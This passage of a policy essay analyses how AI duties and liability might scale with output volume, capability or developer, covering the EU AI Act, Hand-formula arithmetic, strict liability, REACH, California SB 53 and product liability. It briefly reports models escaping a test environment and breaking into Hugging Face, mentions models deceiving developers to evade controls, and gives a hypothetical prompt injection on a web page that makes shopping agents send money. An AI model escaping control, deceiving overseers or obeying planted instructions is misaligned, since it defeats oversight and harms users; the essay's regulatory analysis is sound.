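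The Act makes information flow mainly in the other direction, from supplier to provider. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. A good contract might also require the provider to report faults to the supplier, and the supplier to warn its other customers, but Article 25 doesn't explicitly require either. The law firm Freshfields likewise finds only a few specific rules on the commercial use of general-purpose models along the value chain.

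Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as a hospital would by turning a general chatbot into a triage tool. None of these conditions depends on volume. A company can become a provider by rebranding a system that serves 50 patients, but a deployer doesn't become one just by expanding from 50 patients to 50 million.

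The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot's developer could put that prohibition in its terms of use, and a hospital that ignored it would have a provider's duties without a right to the developer's help.

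The Act does not specify who is responsible when someone modifies a general-purpose model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a modification creates a new model if it uses at least a third of the computing power of the original training. A company could use far less computing power than that and still introduce a defect that reaches millions of people.

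Lange proposes a simpler principle, that duties belong to whoever has control. Whoever controls training owes loyalty in setting its objectives, whoever controls monitoring owes care in carrying it out, and parties that share control share the duties. In the case of the clinics, a developer that runs the model for all 500 companies would have to look for faults that none of them could find alone. The principle would not help if the companies downloaded the model and ran it themselves, a case Lange leaves open.

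### Splitting a deployment

Under the AI Act, companies would rarely save money by dividing one deployment into several, though they may be tempted to whenever the law treats each separately. Each part would carry the full list of duties, so a company that split its hiring system into ten would need ten sets of documents. It would also still have to report incidents, since one incident is enough to require a report. The simplified rules for small companies exclude those with partner or linked enterprises, which should stop a large company from qualifying through small subsidiaries.

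Splitting a system could still make faults harder to find. If the employer with 1,000 applicants of each sex divided its screening system among ten regional offices, each office would have 100 of each. The gap between men and women in each office would be six people, and every office could honestly report that it might be chance. Article 72 guards against this if the ten systems have the same provider and the provider pools their data. The article is less useful if the company gives each office a slightly different version and treats the versions as separate systems with separate monitoring plans. A regulator would then have to insist on combining the records of systems that share a model, even if the company calls them separate systems.

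## The case for a duty that grows with expected total harm

The AI Act gives a clinic that triages 100 patients the same core duties as a health service that triages 900 million. Legislators could instead tie oversight to expected total harm, N × p × H, which would give the health service far greater duties. Under this approach, every operator should take the precautions that prevent more harm than they cost, including some that are justified only at high volume. An operator with ten times the outputs would not necessarily have to spend ten times as much.

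### Which precautions depend on volume

Let Δp be the amount by which a precaution lowers the error rate. Volume cancels out for a per-output precaution, as it did for the two hospitals. If the precaution costs b each time, it is worth taking if:

b < Δp × H

A one-time precaution costs F however many outputs it protects, so it is worth taking if:

F < N × Δp × H, or equivalently N > F / (Δp × H)

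Volume determines whether a precaution with a fixed cost is worthwhile. If a $500,000 test programme prevents one harmful output in a million, and a harmful output does $10,000 of harm on average, the programme prevents one cent of expected harm per output and pays for itself at 50 million outputs. A human reviewer who costs 50 cents an output and prevents the same one cent of harm is not worth paying at any volume, because the cost grows in proportion to the harm prevented. At 50 million outputs, the reviews would cost $25 million and prevent $500,000 of harm. Only outputs produced while the precaution works should be counted, so if the operator replaces its model every six months and must then repeat the tests, only six months of outputs count.

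In *Technology & Torts*, De Mot and Depoorter (2010) distinguish durable from nondurable precautions, following the legal scholar Mark Grady. A dialysis machine is durable, but a nurse still has to connect it to each patient and keep checking it. In their example, a nurse must make 500 checks a year, and extra training would raise the share remembered from 99% to 100%. They calculate that the training costs $20,000 more and prevents $10,000 of harm, so it isn't worth buying, and the nurse will miss about five checks a year. Negligence law generally doesn't excuse such lapses. However, the training costs the same regardless of the number of checks, so on the same figures it would be worth buying for a nurse with more than about 1,050 checks a year.

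Volume can also make human review worthwhile. Suppose outputs carry an average of one cent of expected harm each, and a $500,000 filter flags the 1% that account for 90% of that harm. Each flagged output then carries 90 cents of expected harm, so a 50-cent review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches the errors. Averaged over all outputs, the reviews cost 0.5 cents and prevent 0.9 cents of harm. The saving of 0.4 cents per output covers the cost of the filter at 125 million outputs, so the operator owes the filter and the reviewers only above that volume.

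Spending should usually rise more slowly than volume, because the cheapest improvements come first. If a system starts with two harmful outputs per million and each $500,000 programme halves the rate, the first programme becomes worth buying at 50 million outputs, the second at 100 million, the third at 200 million, and so on.

| Outputs | Programmes worth buying | Total cost | Cost per output | Harmful outputs remaining |
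|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0 | $0 | 0 | 60 |
| 300 million | 3 | $1.5 million | 0.5 cents | 75 |
| 3 billion | 6 | $3 million | 0.1 cents | 94 |

The operator with 3 billion outputs still harms the most people, but each of its outputs is 64 times safer than one from the smallest operator. Supporters of equal care would object mainly that the smallest operator's users get the worst protection.

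Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *A revised model of unilateral accidents*, argue that the level of care due and the level of activity must in general be worked out together. Economists had often assumed that a court could decide how much care was due without knowing the level of activity, but Nussim and Tabbach argue that this holds only under very restrictive assumptions.

### Paying for every accident

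A court that applies the Hand formula can consider the volume of outputs when it decides whether an operator should have bought the test programme, but it will seldom consider whether the operator should have produced so many. The economist Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed why this omission matters.

Even careful drivers occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence law they don't have to pay for those accidents, so they have no reason to count them when deciding whether to make a trip. Courts look at a driver's speed but, as *Negligence and insufficient activity* points out, they do not investigate whether the driver's mileage was socially desirable. As a result, people drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, and will make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the harm they can expect it to cause.

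Shavell extended the argument to businesses, using taxis as an example. If careful taxi drivers pay nothing for accidents, competition keeps fares too low and people take too many rides. Strict liability raises fares by the expected cost of the accidents, so people take fewer rides.

The same argument applies to an AI operator that has taken every worthwhile precaution and still does one cent of expected harm per output. If an output costs a tenth of a cent to produce and is worth half a cent to the user, a negligence rule lets the operator sell it at a profit, even though it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the operator would need to charge at least 1.1 cents, and the user would do without. The operator would owe $10 million for the harm from a billion outputs and $20 million for the harm from two billion, even if the law set no volume threshold. The operator would also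 buy the $500,000 test programme voluntarily at 50 million outputs, because the programme would save more in compensation than it cost.

Shavell explains that courts leave the amount of an activity out of the standard of care because they would struggle to judge how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. He noted that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out, such as how much a firm spends on safety research. For AI developers, research spending may matter more than the number of outputs, because research is a one-time precaution that can protect billions of outputs, and a judge would find it very hard to say how much was enough.

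Strict liability adds less if users already know the risks. In Shavell's example, diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning will take that risk into account and eat out the right amount, even if careful restaurants pay no damages. But few chatbot users know whether their risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, and someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it.

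The person who decides how much to use the system also has to pay for each use. Shavell found that strict liability works less well for durable goods such as lawnmowers. The price of a mower can include the expected cost of accidents, but once people have bought one, that price gives them no reason to mow less often. A chatbot with a flat monthly fee has the same problem, because another question costs the user nothing. Strict liability would raise the fee and lead some people to cancel, but the rest might ask as many questions as before. An operator could respond by charging per output or capping use.

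American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability this broadly. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, says courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that they should drop the second requirement. If they keep that requirement, strict liability will become less likely to apply to an AI system as more people use it and its total harm grows. *Acting with AI* (2026) would use strict or product liability mainly where a defect in a system working as a bounded tool causes the harm. Where harm comes from sustained joint work by a person and an AI system, it would have courts examine how the two shared authority, though it accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that is missing.

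### One person's risk and everybody's risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a given period. Population risk is the total harm expected across everyone exposed. A chatbot user has the same individual risk whether the chatbot has a thousand other users or a billion, but population risk grows with every user who joins.

Regulators of dangerous industries use both measures. They also look separately at the chance that one accident will kill many people, which British and Dutch regulators call societal risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as very low, and one in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should bear for the wider good. For major industrial sites, it also regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as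 intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

The two measures can give very different results for the same site. A chemical works might have 10,000 neighbours and a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 50 of them. If all the neighbours are equally likely to be among the dead, each has an annual risk of one in a million, which HSE regards as very low. But the works as a whole is at the limit of what HSE will tolerate.

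This limit supports looking beyond risk to the individual, but not simply counting the people harmed, because it covers deaths in a single event. A chatbot that contributed to 50 deaths in 50 separate homes would not reach it. HSE based the limit on the risk ministers had accepted around the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations.

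HSE says that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed nearly 40 people a year in Great Britain, or about one person in 1.5 million. That individual risk was below the level HSE regards as very low, but HSE still enforced safety checks on gas appliances, partly because unscrupulous landlords were skipping them and putting young tenants at greater risk. Britain also introduced licences for adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, even though the historical risk of death was low. Regulators evidently consider who gets hurt and why, as well as how many.

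Regulators do seem to give some weight to the number of people at risk. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) cite an earlier review in which the size of the exposed population influenced whether American agencies regulated smaller risks. According to the Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, rules for major hazards in the Netherlands give extra weight to large death tolls, so one accident that kills 100 people counts for more than ten that kill ten each. The country's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences, by contrast, count every death equally, as N × p × H does. A regulator who adopted the total-harm view for AI would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice matters most for correlated failures, when one defect harms many people at once.

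### Chemicals by the tonne

The European Union already ties duties to volume for chemicals. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires companies to register most substances that they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The article that contains the basic rule has the title "No data, no market". The information a company must supply then depends on its annual tonnage:

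| Tonnes a year, per company | Information required | Examples of what each step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Annex VII | Physical properties, skin irritation, basic tests for genetic damage |
| 10 or more | Annexes VII and VIII | Repeated doses over about a month |
| 100 or more | The above, plus proposals for Annex IX tests | Repeated doses over about three months, effects on unborn young |
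| 1,000 or more | The above, plus proposals for Annex X tests | Longer-term and reproductive effects |

The requirements are cumulative, and companies must also prepare a chemical safety report at 10 tonnes or more, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. A company that reaches the next threshold must tell the European Chemicals Agency immediately. Companies submit proposals for the most demanding studies, and the agency decides which tests they should run.

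The steps make sense for precautions that a company takes only once. A three-month toxicity study costs about the same whether the company sells one tonne or a thousand, so it is easier to justify for the larger quantity.

Weight is a crude measure of harm, since a tonne of a potent carcinogen can do far more damage than a thousand tonnes of something mild. REACH therefore bases its requirements on hazard as well as tonnage. According to the summary by Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), substances in the lowest band that were already on the market when REACH began need the full Annex VII information only if they meet certain criteria for concern. Otherwise, information on their physical and chemical properties is enough. REACH can also restrict especially dangerous substances whatever the tonnage.

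Applying REACH's approach to AI would cause two problems. REACH counts tonnes per manufacturer or importer, so ten companies that each import nine tonnes of a substance stay in the lowest band, although 90 tonnes enter the market. An equivalent rule for AI would miss a defect spread across the systems of 500 small companies that use the same model. Chemicals also don't change, so a toxicity study of benzene will still apply in twenty years, while a test of a language model may be out of date after the next update. The "one-time" cost F may therefore recur several times a year, which raises the volume at which the precaution becomes worthwhile.

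### Whose estimates?

The threshold of 50 million outputs depends on estimates of F, Δp and H, which usually only the operator can make. If the programme prevents one harmful output in 100,000, the threshold falls to 5 million. If it prevents one in ten million, the threshold rises to 500 million. An operator with 40 million outputs would be above the first threshold but below the second, so it has a reason to prefer the lower estimate of how much harm the programme prevents.

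Such low rates would be expensive to measure, even for an honest operator. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one harmful error in a million outputs, someone would have to check about 3 million outputs and find no errors. At 50 cents per check, this would cost $1.5 million, three times the cost of the test programme. Measuring how much the programme reduces the rate would take many more checks.

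*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that developers could claim to foresee enormous benefits from AI agents while their lawyers insist that nobody could have predicted the harm. The paper describes a version of the negligence test that weighs an activity's risk against its expected utility. That version makes this defence stronger than Hand's does, because under Hand's a large total benefit doesn't excuse leaving out a worthwhile precaution.

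Under strict liability, courts would add up actual losses instead of estimating them in advance, but the operator will bear the total harm only if victims can identify the cause, prove it and collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how hard it can be to trace harms to particular design choices, especially when companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk, and when developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. A company that goes bankrupt will not pay the full amount either. If only one victim in twenty gets paid, the operator's expected bill falls from one cent per output to a twentieth of a cent, and it would have no financial reason to buy the test programme until it reached a billion outputs. In Nussim and Tabbach's model, however, underestimated damages can sometimes lead to too much care or too little activity.

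Regulators could partly address this by setting default values for Δp and H for each kind of use and letting operators substitute values supported by better evidence. Operators of safe systems would then have a reason to pay for measurement. As with REACH, a company would bear the consequences of having no data. A default that was too high would still burden small operators, who could least afford the tests needed to disprove it.

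Rough numbers are often good enough. With 900 million outputs, a health service is above the threshold even if the programme is only a tenth as effective as expected. A clinic with 100 outputs is below it on any plausible estimate. The estimates matter mainly for operators in between, who also have the most to gain from adjusting their size.

### Staying below the line

If the law requires operators with 50 million or more outputs to run a $500,000 oversight programme, growth can reduce their profits. An operator that earns half a cent per output makes $250,000 just below the threshold, and after crossing it won't make that much again until it reaches 150 million outputs. A company that expects to end up between 50 and 150 million would do better to stay just below the threshold. Strict liability does not create this incentive, because the bill for harm rises with each output.

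Evidence from livestock farms suggests that some companies choose a size just below a regulatory cutoff to avoid stricter rules. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its rules on how large farms handle manure. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, compared census data from 2002 and 2007 for farms that raise pigs to market weight, where the stricter rules applied from 2,500 animals. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across that size, but by 2007 an unexpectedly large number were just below it. They estimated that 8% of potentially regulated farms near the threshold had avoided regulation this way, and up to 23% in some states.

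Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, tested for sudden changes at the threshold and found that most of the avoidance came from new farms that entered the industry just below it. The incentive to grow remained strong, and the number of farms with more than 3,500 pigs increased over the same period.

An 8% avoidance rate would probably not defeat a rule for AI, but the rate among AI operators could be quite different. A farmer can't easily change the size of a barn built for 2,400 pigs, while an AI operator could cap its traffic in an afternoon or send some of it through another company. It could also change what counts as an output, for instance by combining several answers into one long reply. However, many AI companies value growth so highly that a $500,000 programme would hardly influence them.

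Companies can also avoid a duty based on category rather than size by staying out of the category. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would hold agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard of care, and warns that well-resourced developers might respond by not building such agents. This would be a bad outcome if specialised agents made fewer mistakes than the general ones people used instead.

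Regulators can make avoidance less attractive. ADEQ's *Table of Regulatory Definitions of Large CAFOs, Medium CAFO, and Small CAFOs* explains that they can regulate a livestock farm below the cutoff if it contributes significantly to pollution. A regulator could have the same power over an AI operator with 49 million outputs and a poor safety record. HSE's limit on large accidents treats all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, so the company gains nothing by dividing them on paper. An AI rule could similarly add up the outputs of all systems that share a model and are under common control. Increasing obligations in many small steps would also work better than in one large step, because each increase would give companies less reason to limit their output.

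### The load on successful systems

Operators of popular systems would pay the most in dollars under a duty based on total harm. They can object that this punishes them for being useful, since people mostly use a system more because it helps them. But the benefits grow with volume too, and in the earlier table the cost per output falls from half a cent at 300 million outputs to a tenth of a cent at 3 billion. A fixed list of duties would be harder on their small competitors.

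In *Does Size Matter?*, the law professor Bradford examines the many American rules that exempt small businesses, often based on assets or number of employees. In the article's model, as summarized by AcaWiki, exemptions are efficient because part of the cost of complying is fixed, while the benefit of regulation grows with the size of the business. Lighter duties for small businesses have the same advantage as full exemptions. The case becomes less clear once the model includes the cost of running the exemptions, such as working out who qualifies.

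Exempting small operators also allows more harm when together they make up a large industry. On the table's figures, one operator with 300 million outputs would buy three programmes for $1.5 million and leave 75 harmful outputs, which do $750,000 of harm. Ten operators with 30 million outputs each would buy none and leave 600 harmful outputs in total, which do $6 million of harm. A court applying the Hand formula to each of the ten separately would find none of them negligent. If they all use the same model, its developer could run the tests for all of them. If they use different models, society may have to choose between more competitors and fewer accidents.

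A minimum duty for everyone would answer part of the complaint about unequal protection. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice however briefly a danger lasts. If good practice requires a guard over a machine's moving parts, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a few minutes. HSE also sets a limit on individual risk that applies almost regardless of the benefits. Below that limit, it weighs the cost of further precautions against the harm they would prevent. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum error rate for drug doses, for example, and then require more from operators as their expected total harm grew. The 300-patient hospital would have to stay within the maximum or stop using the system.

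The Hand formula justifies some of this minimum. An automatic check that costs half a cent per output and prevents one cent of harm is worth running from the first output, because its cost and the harm it prevents both grow in proportion to volume. Legislators would still have to avoid basing the rest of the list on what the largest operators do. HSE gives the example of making furniture factories as clean as factories that produce medicines, which would reduce risk but make no sense.

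Greater severity also lowers the threshold. If the average harmful output did $1 billion of damage instead of $10,000, the same $500,000 programme would pay for itself after 500 outputs. An operator could produce that many on the morning of the launch, so it would have to run the tests before then, however few users it expected.

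## The case for setting duties by capability or developer, whatever the volume

If each failure did $500 billion of damage, the $500,000 test programme would be worth its cost even for a single output, so volume would no longer affect whether the developer should run it. People who want duties to depend on a system's capabilities or developer mostly have harms of this size in mind, such as a biological weapon made with AI help.

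The formula N × p × H would still work if someone could estimate p, but nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened. Legislators therefore use something they can observe beforehand, such as the computing power used in training, as a sign that p × H may be very large.

Duties triggered by volume can also take effect too late. Suppose each output has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the law imposes duties from the millionth output. There is a 63% chance that a catastrophe will have happened by then. Starting at 10,000 outputs would cut the chance to 1%, which is still alarming. Some disasters don't require the developer's system to produce anything. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it on other machines, where the developer can't count or stop its outputs.

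California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

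### Models without public users

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A rule that counted public users would count none during that time, however much the model produced. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

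Internal outputs may also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper point out that employees sometimes use versions of a model that comply with any request, and that companies can let internal systems change experimental code or start training runs, which they would never let a customer's chatbot do. Companies also use current models to help build the next ones, so a fault that nobody outside the company can see may affect later products.

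In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). SB 53 might not require developers to report a similar break-in. It gives them 15 days to report "critical safety incidents". But if nobody is hurt and the damage falls short of a catastrophe, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk.

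Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers internal use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use, but IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An AI company could describe much of its staff's work as research.

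SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. This is better than counting users, but Kwon and Casper observe that the state receives the summaries without the underlying evaluation data and has no independent way to verify them. Developers must also follow their own published safety plans, but according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the law sets no minimum standard for what the plans contain.

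### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing duties on the company that develops AI rather than on its models or their uses, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier.

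Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to regulating models is that the usual trigger, training compute, is a poor guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by working on a question for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They say that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that month that set its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data.

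Legislators could tie duties to dangerous capabilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think regulating uses would miss some of the most serious risks while burdening far more people. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it and may be the ones it deceives. They criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about employment. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

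They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. A chatbot that its developer keeps updating is more like a bank account than a pill.

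The paper deliberately leaves the duties open. They could range from disclosing a developer's riskiest activities to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Between these extremes, the law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety audits before risky decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more specific about disclosure. They suggest that developers could regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, so the law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

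These are good reasons to regulate the company, but they don't show that volume is irrelevant. The comparison with banks rests partly on the risk that a system used by hundreds of millions of people could fail everywhere at once, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. That risk comes from volume and is only loosely related to research spending, since a company could spend $50 million adapting somebody else's model and still reach 100 million people.

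### What each trigger measures

Legislators have mostly combined several triggers:

| Law | Trigger | What it stands in for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 training operations | Capability | Small models that reason for longer |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Capability and ability to pay | Well-funded developers with little revenue |
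| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach | A few business users with enormous output |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | Reach | Internal use and most other chatbots |

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reflects the 2026 amendments, a general-purpose model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which would make it a model with systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

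Some of the resulting duties apply to the whole company, even though a property of the model triggers them. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), which is a practical argument for triggers that select a few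 developers.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, 10,000 registered business users are enough to presume that a model has a high impact through its reach. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. But these are factors in an overall assessment, so a small model with a billion users acquires systemic-risk duties only if the Commission decides to impose them. In California and New York, the same model would fall outside the frontier laws.

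New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large. An amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

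The revenue test spares companies that could not afford the paperwork, but it can also exempt a well-funded company that uses its model only internally. Suppose investors give a company $5 billion to train a frontier model that only its own researchers use. With no revenue, the company does not count as a large developer under SB 53, so it need not publish a safety plan or send the state summaries of internal risk. Because it has released nothing, it owes no transparency report either. It would still have to report critical incidents, but most of the law would not apply to it, even though this kind of internal use is what worries people. Revenue depends heavily on sales, so California has brought back something close to a volume test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover this company.

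China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to companion apps and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach either of two user thresholds. Each assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Providers must also have moderation staff and technology in proportion to the service's scale. The pre-launch assessment therefore applies even to the smallest provider, while growth brings a further assessment and continuing moderation costs. The rules exclude customer service bots and work assistants, and probably internal use too.

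### Ordinary harm

Most of the known harm from AI is ordinary and spread over many users. Nobody has counted it reliably, but court cases have involved a wrong answer about air fares, face scans taken without consent and a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI harms into six groups: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly concerns security threats.

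A harm may kill many people and still fall outside that definition. If a faulty medical chatbot poisoned 60 patients in one afternoon, the incident would be big enough, but a dosing error is not one of the listed kinds. If a companion app contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would probably count as 60 separate incidents, each far too small.

Less capable models can even be riskier. An old, cheap model will probably get more doses wrong than a frontier model, so a law that exempted weaker models would exempt the ones most likely to make this mistake.

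Supporters of capability triggers can reply that they never meant the triggers to deal with wrong doses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect other rules to operate alongside theirs, as consumer protection law does in banking. Curl and Rozenshtein count almost 150 AI bills that American states passed in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decisions. A legislature could require the developer of a powerful model to test it for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, and separately require any operator with 50 million outputs to look for common errors, whether or not it also developed the model.

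This reply answers most of the objection, but some harms belong to both kinds. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page that trick the shopping agents of 100 million users into sending $20 each. No agent needed unusual ability, and no user lost much, but the total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's figure for property damage. The operator should have tested for this because it had so many users, but a regulator that dealt only with capability might not have asked it to.

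Other systems could escape both triggers. A small company might build a model well behind the frontier, with few users, that can still help someone make a weapon. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further laws. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But these are supposed to track the frontier, so updating them could move the threshold further from the small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They worry that strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

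## What product safety and liability law does with volume

Legislators, courts and regulators were dealing with mass production long before AI. The number of units sold matters very little when a court decides whether a manufacturer must pay for an injury, but regulators openly use it to decide who must report faults and how often.

### One bad unit or a bad design

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes a single unit differ from its design when it leaves the factory, such as a hairline crack that causes a bottle to explode in a waiter's hand. A design defect is present in every unit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, gives the example of a kite made of material that conducts electricity. Such a kite can electrocute someone if it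 tangles in a power line, even though the factory made it as planned.

American courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. A waiter injured by a defective bottle doesn't have to show that the bottler was careless, and the bottler can't defend itself by showing that its other 999,999 bottles were sound. For design defects, most courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, and many expect the victim to identify a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. The Consumer Product Safety Commission similarly doesn't consider a knife's sharp blade a defect, even though it can cause serious injury, because a blunt knife would be useless.

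A chatbot's wrong answer about a paracetamol dose at first seems to resemble the cracked bottle, because it is rare, unintended and unlike the chatbot's other answers. If courts accepted that comparison, the operator would be strictly liable for each wrong dose, regardless of the chatbot's error rate.

The kite is a better comparison than the bottle. The bottle differs physically from its design, but a chatbot normally gives its wrong answers with the same code and weights as its right ones. Its developer also chose the randomness that makes replies vary, so everyone who asks the question runs the same risk. A true manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy of the model on one server, which garbled answers that every other copy got right.

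If courts treat wrong answers as design defects, an operator's volume can affect its liability, because courts weigh the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. An operator pays for a redesign once, however many answers its system gives, so a court could find the redesign reasonable for a large operator and unreasonable for a small one, as it could under the Hand formula. Two parents whose children got the same wrong dose might then get different verdicts if they used different operators' systems. That could not happen if courts treated the wrong answer as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle.

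### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are later substantially modified or updated, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Developers update chatbots so often that this exception may soon cover most of them.

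The directive covers software, so an injured person no longer has to argue that software is a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the directive lists, such as any ability to keep learning after the sale. The number of units or users is not on the list. According to the preamble, information is not itself a product, so a claimant would probably have to show that the chatbot was defective, not just that its answer was wrong.

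Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the cause was software under their control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore remains responsible as long as it can change the model. It can still argue that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but this must have been true throughout the time it controlled the model, not only on the day of release.

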